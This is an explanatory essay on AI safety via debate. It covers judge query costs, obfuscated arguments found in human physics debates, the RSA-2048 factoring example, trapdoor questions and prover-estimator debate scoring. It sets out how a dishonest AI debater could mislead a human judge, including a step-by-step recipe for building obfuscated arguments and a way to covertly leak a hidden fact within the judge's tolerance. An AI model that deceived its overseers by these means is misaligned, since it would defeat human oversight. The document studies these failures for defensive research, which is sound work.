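The judge's number of queries in Theorem 6.2 does not depend on T. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call it constant when K is also fixed, which could suggest a handful of questions. Their protocol and proof give explicit formulas, so the number can be calculated for the robust case K = 1. The formulas use the natural logarithm.

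| Quantity | Formula | Value for K = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale, d | 150K, rounded up | 150 |
| How close an honest Alice's report comes to the true probability | 1/(8d) | 0.08 percentage points |
| Gap at which the judge rules against Alice | 1/(4d) | 0.17 percentage points |
| Gap at which an honest Bob aborts | 1/(2d) | 0.33 percentage points |
| Human answers the judge collects after an abort | 192 d² log 100 | 19.9 million |
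| Answers an honest debater predicts per step, if T is a million | 192 d² log(100T) | 80 million |

To settle whether 3/4 of people see a clear flaw in one caffeine study, the judge therefore needs about 20 million answers. At a minute each, that is roughly 166 years of full-time work. The number is constant in the sense that it doesn't depend on the program's length, so a program of a trillion steps needs no more answers. But it grows with the square of K, reaching about two billion at K = 10.

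The protocol saves human effort only when the program would otherwise ask people more questions than this. A meta-analysis of 200 studies needs about 200 judgements of whether a study is flawed, so the researcher would do much better to ask people directly.

The judge's sample is as large as 20 million partly because the proof is cautious. The proof lets misreporting lower the honest side's chance of winning by at most 1/150, although the gap between 2/3 and one half leaves room for a much larger drop. Setting d to 10 instead of 150 in the same proof cuts the sample to about 88,000 and still gives the honest side at least a 54% chance of winning on true claims and 52% on false ones. A sample of 88,000 is still far more than a handful of questions, so a developer would probably use a reward model, a program trained to imitate human raters, to supply most of the answers. This would cost less,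 but the judge would inherit the reward model's mistakes.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also formalised Theorem 6.2 in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The constants in the formal version differ from the printed ones, and they advise readers who are unsure to "trust the formalized constants". The figure of 20 million therefore applies to the printed protocol and is not necessarily the minimum a judge would need.

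The Lean proof shows that the honest side wins with the required probability. According to its documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the proof measures time only in oracle queries and ignores memory. It also uses a slightly weaker Lipschitz condition than the paper, which makes the theorem slightly stronger. The random numbers come from outside the debate, so only the paper's proof covers the joint coin-flipping between copies. Irving described the theorem as fairly simple and the paper as "just a baby step".

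The judge's tolerance also lets a debater pursue goals unrelated to the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, studied a debater who wants both to win and to reveal something about an unrelated hidden fact. Alice can nudge her probabilities up or down within the tolerance according to that fact. Each nudge reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds while her chance of winning hardly changes. The completeness and soundness conditions don't rule this out because they concern only the verdict. Holland and colleagues propose that the judge also check for errors that persist in one direction across many rounds, which limits how much Alice can reveal but gives the judge more work.

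### Solutions the debater has to find

In the theorems so far, both debaters receive the program M along with the question. Often nobody has a program for finding the answer, only a way of checking a proposed one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues handle this case with a witness, as in NP. Alice first proposes a solution w, and the debate then proceeds as before, with M as the program that checks w.

In the caffeine example, the researcher might supply only the question. Alice then has to produce the plan, justify each part of it and carry it out. M becomes the instruction to check that every step of the plan and its justification is clearly correct, and then execute the plan. The work required is essentially the same as before, so a person may have to judge only one step of a very long argument, or one step many times if the oracle is stochastic.

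This version extends debate to problems where checking a solution is feasible but finding one may not be. The theorem gives the honest debaters w as part of their input, so their time doesn't include finding it. If the university wants to fit 400 exams into ten time slots and no timetable works, Bob can refute any timetable Alice proposes by pointing to one clash. But if a working timetable exists and Alice can't find it, she loses even though she is on the true side. The theorem is therefore more useful for rejecting bad solutions than for ensuring that a debater finds a good one.

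### What the honest debater has to be good at

Even with M, the honest debater needs to predict human judgements very accurately. In the theorems, the debaters get these judgements from the oracle without error, but real models make mistakes. Suppose Alice is on the true side of a debate with a million fixed-answer queries and has a one-in-a-million chance of mispredicting each answer. Her chance of writing a transcript with no errors is only about 37%. If there is an error, an opponent with unlimited computing power will find it, and the judge will rule against her.

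Bob's task leaves more room for error, because he needs to be right about only one faulty step to defeat a false transcript. If Alice has made several errors, he can choose the one he is surest of.

The stochastic protocol uses probabilities instead of exact answers, but it tolerates only small errors in them. With K = 1 and the printed constants, an honest Alice who is one percentage point off at any step will almost certainly lose if Bob aborts there. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may make AI systems too powerful in this respect. They leave open whether the theorems still hold if the debaters' oracle is only approximately correct. They also ask what happens when the human answers are wrong on some questions (discussed in a later section).

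Accurate prediction still matters after training. In the 2018 scheme, a user could take the trained model's answer and skip the debate. In doubly-efficient debate, the debate still runs each time someone uses the system, but without human judges. The user trusts Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw. If Bob misses errors that a person would have caught, the user gets a wrong answer without any warning.

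A person must also be able to judge every step of the argument, and the whole argument must be short enough for Alice to write down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers the objection that some AI reasoning may be impossible to break into human-sized steps. It answers with the extended Church-Turing thesis, the hypothesis that a standard computer can simulate any other computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement is a computation too, so a version of the model's reasoning in human-sized steps should be at most polynomially longer than the original.

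But "polynomially longer" can still be far too long. If the length of the human-sized version is the cube of the original, 10,000 steps of the model's reasoning become a trillion. The post describes a hypothetical model that has learned a quick and reliable shortcut during training, but spelling out the reasons behind the shortcut would take about as many steps as there are training data points. Such a model could give the right answer within seconds but be unable to write the transcript that the theorem requires.

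Alice can write less by giving the argument in large steps and expanding only the one that Bob challenges. If an argument has 1,000 large steps and each expands into 1,000 small ones, she writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. This works only if Bob can tell which large step is wrong, and a dishonest Alice can sometimes build an argument in which neither of them can find the wrong step.

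## Obfuscated arguments: a known flaw that nobody can locate

Researchers at OpenAI ran into arguments of this kind in 2019 and 2020, when they had people play the debate game. Human experts stood in for powerful AI systems, and laypeople judged. If an expert could mislead a layperson even with an honest expert objecting, a powerful model could probably do the same to any human judge.

### Physics debates between people

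Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the set-up in *Writeup* (2020). One debater honestly defended the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide.

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but a careful grasp of concepts. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water.)

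At first, the debaters wrote free text in turns of up to 350 characters, and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged the transcripts. The workers tended to rush, but the debates were also unreliable when smart, motivated judges questioned the debaters and spent about an hour on the task. The team later accepted only judges who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so the judges were attentive but still needed the debaters' help.

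By December 2020, the team had found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and had changed the rules to stop them. Barnes and Christiano list these changes in *Debate update*.

| What the dishonest debater did | The rule that countered it |
|---|---|
| Dodged questions and steered away from weak points | Each round consists of a few explicit claims, the next round concerns only one of them, and the last round decides the debate |
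| Made true claims that together suggested something false | The opponent may dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Changed what a phrase such as "the iceberg" meant | The opponent may cross-examine an earlier copy of the debater |
| Kept returning to the same question so that the debate never ended | Choosing the next claim costs a few points |
| Gave a claim a 99.99% chance when 98% was right | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities instead of simply winning or losing |

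Nobody can copy a person, so the human debaters imitated cross-examination by going back and replaying a round whenever an answer surprised the opponent.

Several of these rules work only if the honest debater knows where the opponent's mistake is. Barnes explained the point penalty for choosing a claim in an interview with Filan (2021). An honest debater recovers the points by following a real mistake down to something obviously wrong, while a dishonest debater keeps losing points because the honest side has made no mistake to find. The team also told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, and the rules treated an argument as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it.

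Barnes discovered the weakness in this assumption while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, both pipes had to squirt equally far, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could cite Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. Applied to the pipes, the principle seemed to show that one had higher pressure and so would squirt further. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not say which step was mistaken.

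The debater could have asked the judge to prefer the perpetual motion argument because it was simpler. The researchers didn't want to rely on this. They wanted the judge to settle one small claim, because laypeople are bad at weighing two large arguments against each other.

### The argument trees

Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they can tell, a dishonest debater can build such an argument for every physics question they studied. They published three examples, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each is a tree with the false answer at the top, and each answer is supposed to follow from the dishonest debater's answers to the subquestions below it. Somewhere in the tree, an answer is wrong or does not follow from those below it. They saw no easy way to find the flaw without examining every node, and at the early branches they could not tell which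 half contained it.

A reader of the post noticed that someone who knew only that the conclusion was false would have given the same probabilities as the honest debater in the ball example, spreading the doubt evenly over the parts. This makes the judge's task difficult. If Bob knows that exactly one of 25 claims is false but has no idea which, he should give each a 96% chance of being true, while Alice gives each 100%. The judge sees only one of the claims and will usually find it true.

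Honest arguments can look much like obfuscated ones. For comparison, Barnes and Christiano drew part of an honest argument tree, which had about 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. At the bottom of the tree, the two sides disagreed by at most four percentage points (about 100% versus 96%). The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater there, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable to ask.

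These are case studies. The researchers did not measure how often obfuscated arguments beat an honest opponent or systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. Barnes told Filan that they "haven't robustly experimentally shown" that the strategy works. They had made up a number of these arguments, looked them over, and concluded that a debater could get good at the strategy with practice.

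Brown-Cohen and colleagues later wrote that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work, and that debates in some settings may tend to end up obfuscated. The second claim goes further than the evidence. The trees show that capable people who set out to build such arguments can produce some whose flaws they cannot find themselves, but not how often AI debaters would learn to do this.

### What makes an argument obfuscated

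Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated when both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong and three further things are true:

- A small number of flawed steps make the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that searching it in any simple way is unlikely to turn up a flaw.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

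A judge who rejects such arguments would also have to reject honest arguments that are very long and would fail if a few steps were wrong. A dishonest opponent can say that these must have a flaw somewhere, too. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it is probably sound, and another who says it probably isn't. Any step the judge checks will always be correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the obfuscated one.

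The honest debater must also be unable to convince the judge that an opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. Sometimes this is because the opponent might have missed it. In other cases the honest debater doesn't know whether the opponent would have found it, or knows only from an intuition built up over many examples, which is hard to put into an argument.

Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe for building these arguments:

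1. Start with the answer to be defended, whether or not it is true.
2. Pick a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong.
3. Make sure that the subclaim would help to support the answer, and that an honest debater might plausibly have made it.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.
5. Defend each of these two claims in the same way.

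After many repetitions, Alice is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

Alice doesn't need to know which of her claims are false, and she is better off not knowing, because when one model plays both sides, Bob can also use anything she knows about the flaw. Irving and colleagues proposed equally strong debaters as the remedy for a mismatch, and that remedy therefore gives no protection here.

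### "No factor in this interval"

The simplest example in *Debate update* is the question of whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that the company RSA released as a challenge. It is the product of two large primes, which nobody has published.

A computer can tell that such a number is composite without finding a factor. If an odd number N is prime, then 2 to the power N − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. For 91, the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't produce its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller-Rabin test, a stronger version of this check, takes well under a second on a 617-digit number. Both debaters can therefore be sure that RSA-2048 is composite.

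Suppose that Alice claims it is prime anyway. In a slightly tidied version of the example, the debate goes like this:

1. Alice points out that a composite number must have a factor no larger than its square root, and claims that RSA-2048 has none in that range.
2. She splits the range into two halves and claims that neither contains a factor.
3. Bob picks a half, Alice splits it again, and they continue.
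4. After about a thousand splits, a single number is left. The judge divides RSA-2048 by it to see whether it is a factor.

For 91, the range runs from 2 to 9. Bob knows where the factor is, so he picks 6 to 9, then 6 to 7, then 7, and wins. If he could reliably pick the right half for RSA-2048, he could factor it. If he guesses, his chance of ending on the factor is about 1 in 10^308.

In the earlier debate about counting primes up to 2²⁰⁰, the question was too hard for any real Bob. Here the question is easy, but Alice made the debate hard by the way she split the question.

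How hard the flaw is to locate depends on what the debaters can compute. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the factors of an 896-bit challenge number, which Weis found with the AI model Claude on September 19. Until then, Alice could have used that number in the same way, but now Bob can look up the factors. The computation took ten days and about 30 years of GPU time, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). The website *Is RSA broken?* still listed 896 bits as the public record on December 1, 2026, and estimated that RSA-2048 is about 35 billion times harder. By that estimate, Bob would need about a trillion GPU-years to factor it.

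Bob can defend his own answer with a primality test and a proof that the test is reliable. But Alice can then raise the same objection he did, that one of the steps in the proof must be wrong, although she doesn't know which.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat debate. The proof for the primality test is short, so an error in it would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048, and Bob may be able to convince the judge of this. A judge could also learn to distrust arguments that list intervals. They worry more about the physics trees, because they found no such giveaway in them.

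### Halving the chance with each split

Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic, where the odds can be worked out exactly. Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true as far as either debater knows, and makes two claims:

(1) A

(2) A ⇒ F, that is, "if A, then F"

Together, (1) and (2) imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of them must be false. It is (1) if A is false and (2) if A is true.

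Alice defends each claim with another statement of the same kind, using B for (1) and C for (2):

(1.1) B ⇒ A

(1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

(2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

(2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Again, each pair implies the claim above it, and only one of the four claims is false:

| Which statements are true | The false claim |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | (1.1) |
| A is false, B is false | (1.2) |
| A is true, C is true | (2.1) |
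| A is true, C is false | (2.2) |

If A, B and C are independent, each of these cases has probability one quarter. The claims take this odd-looking form because if Alice defended A with the simpler pair "B" and "B ⇒ A", B might be false even when A was true, which would give Bob a second false claim to find.

Each further level doubles the number of claims at the bottom and still leaves exactly one false. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, so a debate that follows a random path has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false one. Bob would need about 710 debates for an even chance of catching Alice once. After twenty levels, his chance of catching her in any one debate is less than one in a million.

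The example assumes that somebody can settle a claim at the bottom once the debate reaches it, even though the debaters couldn't settle A. The factoring debate meets this condition because anyone can do the final division.

A dishonest debater is easier to catch when the argument contains more errors. Barnes and colleagues consider debaters who can count things exactly in short ranges but only estimate the count in long ones. Suppose Alice and Bob both know the true total for one very long range, and Alice overstates it by eight. She uses her estimates to divide the total between the two halves, spreading the excess evenly, and does the same at each later split. After 20 splits, about eight of the million or so short ranges have a wrong count. If Bob chooses a half at random at each split, he reaches one of them about once in 131,000 debates. In general, random choices are likely to miss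 the errors when the number of splits is much larger than the base-2 logarithm of the number of errors.

If a conclusion could be wrong only when at least 1% of the claims at the bottom of the argument were wrong, a random check would expose a wrong conclusion about once in 100 debates, however long the argument was. Barnes and Christiano therefore exempt from their pessimism arguments small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, and arguments whose conclusions hold unless they contain many flaws.

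### What limited debaters can establish

These examples led Barnes and Christiano to lower their expectations of debate. The proofs for PSPACE and NEXP need debaters with unlimited computing power, but Barnes and Christiano had hoped that real models would develop internal shortcuts for problems whose full human-readable solution was exponentially long. Debaters could then unpack only the disputed parts of a shortcut.

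They came to think this hope was too optimistic. In their analogy, if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which contains the questions where every "yes" has a short proof that a polynomial-time checker can verify with high probability using coin tosses. MA is named after Merlin, who supplies the proof, and Arthur, who checks it. It is much like NP except for the coin tosses, which most theorists suspect add little.

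The reasoning is that when an honest debater can't tell which branch holds the flaw, checking a few steps proves almost nothing, so the debater has to be able to check the whole argument. An argument that a polynomial-time debater can check in full must have polynomial length, so a single adviser could have written it down for a checker to read. The second debater was supposed to let the judge go far beyond what a single adviser makes possible.

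Barnes and Christiano argued that known protocols were subject to this limit, and that it had already caused serious problems in their human debates. They did not prove that it applies to every possible protocol. They think an expert is often justified in being 90% confident of an answer without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. The expert uses concepts that shorten the reasoning, and may trust them because of long experience. An argument that a layperson can follow has to do without those concepts, so it may be too long and unwieldy for the expert to spot an error in it.

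One reader of *Debate update* suggested that each debater first write out a full argument in language the judge can understand. The opponent could then quote short passages and challenge any that lacked support. The reply was that this is close to how debate would probably run in practice, but that it works only when the argument is short enough to write down. The scheme therefore stays within MA. *Doubly-efficient debate* later turned much the same idea into a theorem.

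Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the work required with an AI system that writes software. It would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Barnes and Christiano add that anyone who can do this could skip the debate and use a model trained to imitate a person to check every step. Debate still has the advantage that a real person can rule on the one disputed step, but the developer needs the complete argument either way.

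### Debating whether the argument is suspicious

If both debaters know that the argument is obfuscated, Bob could make that the subject of the debate. Barnes and Christiano looked for features that would support such a charge. One possible sign is that an obfuscated argument doesn't match the reasons anybody would actually believe its conclusion. But an honest debater who reached an answer by intuition also has to give the judge an argument that differs from their own reasons for believing it. Length isn't a better sign, since honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step.

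Experts may still sense that something is wrong. Barnes gave Filan an example from mechanics, where a problem is often simpler to solve using energy than forces, so a debater who insists on forces looks a little suspicious. In quantum physics, Barnes would have no idea which approaches were reasonable, and most judges are in that position on most subjects.

To persuade them, Bob would have to justify his intuition. In the usual debate method, he would say how many times the energy approach worked in each half of the problems he has seen, and Alice could challenge either figure. But a model that has learned a rule of thumb from its training data doesn't normally keep a record of how well the rule worked on each example. Neither debater could tell which figure was wrong, so the debate about the suspicious argument would become obfuscated too.

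Barnes and Christiano hoped to handle such knowledge separately, using a method called imitative generalization. It searches for a set of written rules that people find plausible and that help them predict the training data, so that nobody has to defend each rule from scratch in every debate. Barnes told Filan they did not yet have a version that seemed likely to work.

Obfuscated arguments may usually be hard to construct. In a comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a reader pointed out that the liar must spread the chance of error over many claims, which is easy in factoring but may be difficult elsewhere. For instance, a lie about how to translate a language might soon contradict itself. The reply was that weaker forms of obfuscation probably occur often, such as when someone asks for the best item and more searching might turn up a better one. In most such cases, Bob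 can win if he gets more computing time than Alice, and the judge can check whether the answer changes when the other side gets the extra time. This remedy works poorly for factoring because a partial search gives Bob almost nothing to show.

### Questions with a planted answer

In the same post, Brown-Cohen and Irving propose a way for Bob to win without finding the flaw. Besides an oracle for human judgement, their formal model has a second oracle that represents what the debaters can work out quickly, and it can answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". In the factoring debate, this second oracle returns "I don't know" for every interval, but Alice writes "no factor" each time. If there are T such claims and each takes T steps to check, Bob needs about T² steps to be sure of catching her, so splitting the problem saves him no work.

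Bob can't show that Alice is wrong about any particular interval, but he may be able to show that she claims to know things she doesn't. He does this with a trapdoor question, which he builds from an answer he already has. In the factoring debate, he multiplies two large primes, which is easy, and asks a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate whether the product has a factor in some interval. With small numbers, he might multiply 11 by 17 and ask whether 187 has a factor between 10 and 13. If the copy says "no", Bob moves the debate to this question, shows that 11 is a factor, and wins.

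For this to work, Bob must be able to make up questions together with their answers, and Alice must be unable to tell them from the real questions in the debate. Brown-Cohen and Irving found that even the first requirement can fail. Their counterexample uses a cryptographic hash function, a public procedure that scrambles any input into a string of fixed length. Anyone can compute the output for a given input, but nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output.

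Suppose the real questions are whether, for a given x, there is a w such that hashing x and w together gives a particular fixed string, such as all zeros. To plant an answer, Bob would need to find an x and a w that hash to that string, which is as impractical for him as it is for Alice.

Planting becomes easy if the question is changed slightly to include the required output. Bob can then pick x and w at random, hash them, and ask Alice whether some w gives that output. He knows that one does, but without seeing w she can't tell his output from a random one. Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest that this freedom to choose the output may explain why Bob can plant answers in some problems but not in others.

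They also tried to guarantee that freedom by assuming that every kind of question turns up as often as its reverse. Bob could then pick a possible solution at random, see whether it passes the test, and reverse the test if it doesn't. But reversing a test can turn an easy question into an intractable one. A computer can quickly decide whether a network has a route of at most a given length between two points. Deciding whether it has a longer route that visits no point twice is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for it would give one for every problem in NP. The assumption would therefore require debaters to handle questions they have no hope of answering.

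Alice has a simpler way to escape. A reader asked why the copy couldn't say "I don't know". Under the proposed rules, that answer sends Bob back to choosing among Alice's original claims, where he is no better off than before. Alice can therefore be confident in the debate and plead ignorance whenever Bob questions a copy.

The reply accepted the difficulty. A judge could count "I don't know" against Alice only if the made-up questions were known to be about as hard as the real ones. Her repeated ignorance about other large numbers would then be evidence that she can't know what she claims about RSA-2048. But Brown-Cohen and Irving did not know how to define this similarity in a precise and useful way. They were already working on a different protocol, in which Bob assigns probabilities to Alice's claims and no longer has to say which one is false. In October 2026, Li and colleagues described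 obfuscated arguments as a major obstacle that this newer protocol avoids only for problems with sufficiently stable decompositions.

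## Prover-estimator debate: giving probabilities instead of naming the flaw

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, splits a claim into pieces and chooses which piece to debate next. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each piece is to be true, so he can spread his doubt over the pieces when he can't locate the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues corrected their 2025 paper in July 2026, changing the scoring and the bound on how much computation Bob needs.

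Alice chooses the next piece, so she could steer the debate away from her own mistakes, but the scoring removes most of the benefit of doing so. After the opening, she gains only by showing that Bob's estimates are wrong, so she gains very little by steering towards a sound piece that Bob already thought was probably sound.

### The rules

Let q be the number of subclaims in each split and d the number of splits. The designer also fixes a number ρ, which limits how much small errors about the subclaims may change the answer to the main claim.

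1. Alice answers the question "yes" or "no".
2. Bob states the probability that the correct answer is "yes".
3. A random draw that neither debater controls turns Bob's probability into a "yes" or a "no". If the result matches Alice's answer, she gets a small opening reward.
4. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
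5. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of answers to the subclaims.
6. A second draw picks one combination according to Bob's probabilities, and a fixed rule turns it into an answer to the current claim. Alice gains if this answer differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she called, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
7. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 4 to 6 start again with that subclaim.
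8. After d splits, Alice makes one more call, and the judge rules on the last subclaim. The score now depends on how Bob's estimate compares with the judge's ruling.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. From step 4 on, her reward in each round is

stake × call × (outcome − estimate),

where the call is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right", and the outcome is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Suppose Bob said 70% and Alice called it too low. A "yes" earns her 0.3 of the stake, and a "no" costs her 0.7. If Bob's estimates for the subclaims also imply 70%, these average out to zero. If they imply 90%, she gains 0.2 of the stake on average.

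Bob is therefore penalized if he contradicts himself between rounds or contradicts the judge at the end. If he starts with a false estimate, he must eventually do one or the other. The reward starts at 1/ρ^(d+1) and grows by a factor of ρ each round until it reaches 1 at the final check. This growth lets Alice recover her earlier losses when Bob's false estimate is exposed. An honest Alice with a sturdy enough argument can guarantee herself an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob.

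At the final check, a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate gives the judge the evidence. As in cross-examination, this stops her from adapting the evidence to the path the debate took.

### One wrong entry among a thousand

To see how the scoring treats an obfuscated argument, suppose Alice claims that all 1,000 entries in a set of accounts are right. The closing balance disagrees with the bank's, so both debaters know that one entry is wrong, but neither can tell which. The judge can check a single entry against its receipt. There are three splits, each into ten parts. The value of ρ is 10, which is what a claim needs if it fails when any one of its ten parts fails.

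| Stage | Current claim | Bob's estimate | What it is compared with | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | all 1,000 entries are right | 0% | Alice's answer, "yes" | 0.0001 |
| Round 1 | the same | 0% | Bob's estimates for ten groups of 100 | 0.001 |
| Round 2 | one group of 100 is right | 90% | his estimates for ten groups of 10 | 0.01 |
| Round 3 | one group of 10 is right | 99% | his estimates for ten single entries | 0.1 |
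| Final check | one entry is right | 99.9% | the judge's ruling | 1 |

In round 1, Bob says that exactly one of the ten groups contains the error and that each is equally likely to contain it. He therefore gives each group a 90% chance of being right, and the chance that all ten are right is still zero, as he said at the start, so Alice gains nothing from comparing these probabilities.

This is why Bob has to give probabilities for whole combinations of answers. If he treated the groups as independent, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten were right would be 35%. That contradicts his opening estimate of 0%, and Alice could gain from having said that estimate was too low.

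The same reasoning keeps Bob consistent in rounds 2 and 3. By the final check, he gives the remaining entry a 99.9% chance of being right. If Alice calls this too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, for an average of zero. If she calls it too high, the gains and losses swap and the average is still zero. She would have done better to answer "no" at the start and collect the opening reward of 0.0001.

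The result is very different if Alice knows which entry is wrong. After lying about the accounts, she can lead the debate to that entry, say Bob's 99.9% is too high, and earn 0.999 for exposing her own lie. That is nearly 10,000 times the opening reward.

Brown-Cohen and Irving introduced the protocol in a blog post, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). A reader asked about a flaw that only Alice can locate, and Irving replied that the theory assumes both debaters have the same heuristics, and that any such result needs some guarantee that "B knows what A knows". So an honest estimator has to know everything the prover knows about where the flaw might be, even though he doesn't have to find it.

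### Estimates that pass every test Alice can apply

The right estimates are obvious for the accounts but less obvious for most arguments. To show that Bob always has suitable estimates, the proof uses outcome indistinguishability. Dwork, Kim and colleagues developed this idea in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) for programs that predict things like a patient's chance of surviving five years after a cancer diagnosis.

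Nobody can observe one patient's probability of survival, only whether the patient survives. Dwork and colleagues therefore ask whether anyone can tell the real outcomes from fake ones drawn at random according to the predictions. Let i be a randomly chosen patient, p̃ the program's prediction for that patient, o* the real outcome and õ an outcome drawn with probability p̃. The predictions are indistinguishable from reality if every test T in a chosen family satisfies

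|P[T(i, o*, p̃) = 1] − P[T(i, õ, p̃) = 1]| ≤ ε.

For example, suppose half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no feasible computation can tell the two groups apart. A program that predicts a 50% chance of survival for everyone then passes every feasible test, even though each patient's true probability is 0 or 1.

In debate, the claims correspond to the patients, the correct answers to the outcomes, and Bob's estimates to the predictions. The tests are whatever a small circuit can compute by consulting Alice, including her calls, her choice of subclaim and the reward she would get. If Bob's estimates pass all these tests, Alice cannot gain reward from the difference between his estimates and the truth.

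Suppose the question is whether a random number from 1 to 100 is prime, and Alice can only tell whether a number is even. There are 24 primes among the 50 odd numbers and one among the 50 even numbers, so Bob can say 48% for every odd number and 2% for every even one. Alice cannot distinguish random answers drawn with these probabilities from the correct answers.

Bob's estimates are still poor guides to individual numbers. He gives 48% to both 91, which is composite, and 97, which is prime. Dwork and colleagues warn more generally that predictions can be indistinguishable from reality to every efficient observer and still be wrong. In debate, this indistinguishability is enough to keep Alice from gaining by lying, but it doesn't make Bob's estimates a reliable second opinion on the question.

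The idea is useful because such predictions can take little computation even when the truth takes a lot. If circuits of size s can carry out the tests, a circuit of size O(s/ε²) can make the predictions, however complicated the truth is. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, trace a closely related result to a 2009 theorem by Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan. The theorem states that any function has a simple stand-in that a given family of tests cannot distinguish from the original. The stand-in can be computed using only O(1/ε²) of those tests.

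The size bound from Dwork and colleagues applies when the tester sees the prediction for the case at hand, as Alice does. If testers can also query the predictor about other cases, the known construction becomes much larger. No construction can avoid most of that growth, under a standard assumption about how hard it is to count groups of mutually connected points in a network. The argument that Bob needs little compute therefore depends on limiting what Alice can ask him.

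### A construction nobody can run

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable Bob exists by showing how to build one with online gradient descent, which starts with a guess and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that reduces the current error.

1. Start by giving every combination of answers the same probability.
2. Look for a test, built from Alice's strategy, that distinguishes Bob's estimates from the correct answers by at least δ on average over the questions.
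3. If there is one, shift Bob's estimates in the direction that test indicates, and adjust them so that they are still valid probabilities.
4. Repeat until no such test is left.

In the prime-number example, Bob starts at 50% for every number. One test checks whether the number is even and the answer is "prime". It accepts 25% of the cases when the answers come from Bob's estimates but only 1% when they are correct, so the correction lowers his estimates for even numbers. For odd numbers, the corresponding figures are 25% and 24%, so his estimates need little or no correction.

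The process has to stop because each correction reduces the distance between Bob's estimates and the truth. A standard theorem about gradient descent limits the number of corrections to O(2^q/δ²), where 2^q is the number of possible combinations of answers to q yes-or-no subclaims.

Step 2 needs the correct answers. Getting them would take exponential time for the questions debate is meant for, so nobody can run the construction. Once constructed, though, Bob needs only the list of corrections, which specifies which of Alice's tests to apply and which way each should move his estimates. Because this list has a modest length, there is a circuit of modest size that computes his estimates, but the proof gives no practical way to find it.

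Such a stand-in may well be hard to find. Casacuberta and colleagues note that learning one from examples can be computationally hard even when the original function is easy. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Jacob Pfau raised the possibility that the existence of small circuits for Bob is too weak on its own to matter in practice. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because training doesn't follow the construction in the proof and Bob would have to learn good estimates from the penalties he receives in debates.

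### What the soundness theorem says

The proof bounds Alice's reward in each round in two steps. First, it replaces the random answers drawn from Bob's estimates with the correct answers. Her reward is one of the tests that cannot distinguish the two, so its average changes by less than δ. Second, when the subclaims have correct answers, the fixed rule gives the correct answer to the current claim, so Alice is betting only that Bob's earlier estimate for this claim was wrong in a particular direction. That estimate was also indistinguishable from the truth, so the bet earns her less than δ on average.

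She can therefore gain at most about 2δ per round, plus the opening reward, which she mostly gets when her answer is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that for every strategy Alice might use and every η > 0, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward below

P[Alice answers correctly] / ρ^(d+1) + η.

If n is the length of the question, this Bob needs a circuit of size

O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²),

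which may consult Alice's strategy at any gate.

This result covers obfuscated arguments of any kind, even if neither debater can answer Alice's subclaims and the main claim depends on tiny errors in them. Brown-Cohen and Irving say that the assumption about sturdy arguments is "required for usefulness, but not for safety". Without it, an honest Alice may fail to earn her reward, but a lying one still gains nothing. A developer could also use the bound to check training. If Alice's average reward against a strong Bob is well below 1/ρ^(d+1), something has gone wrong. She may be lying or have no suitable arguments.

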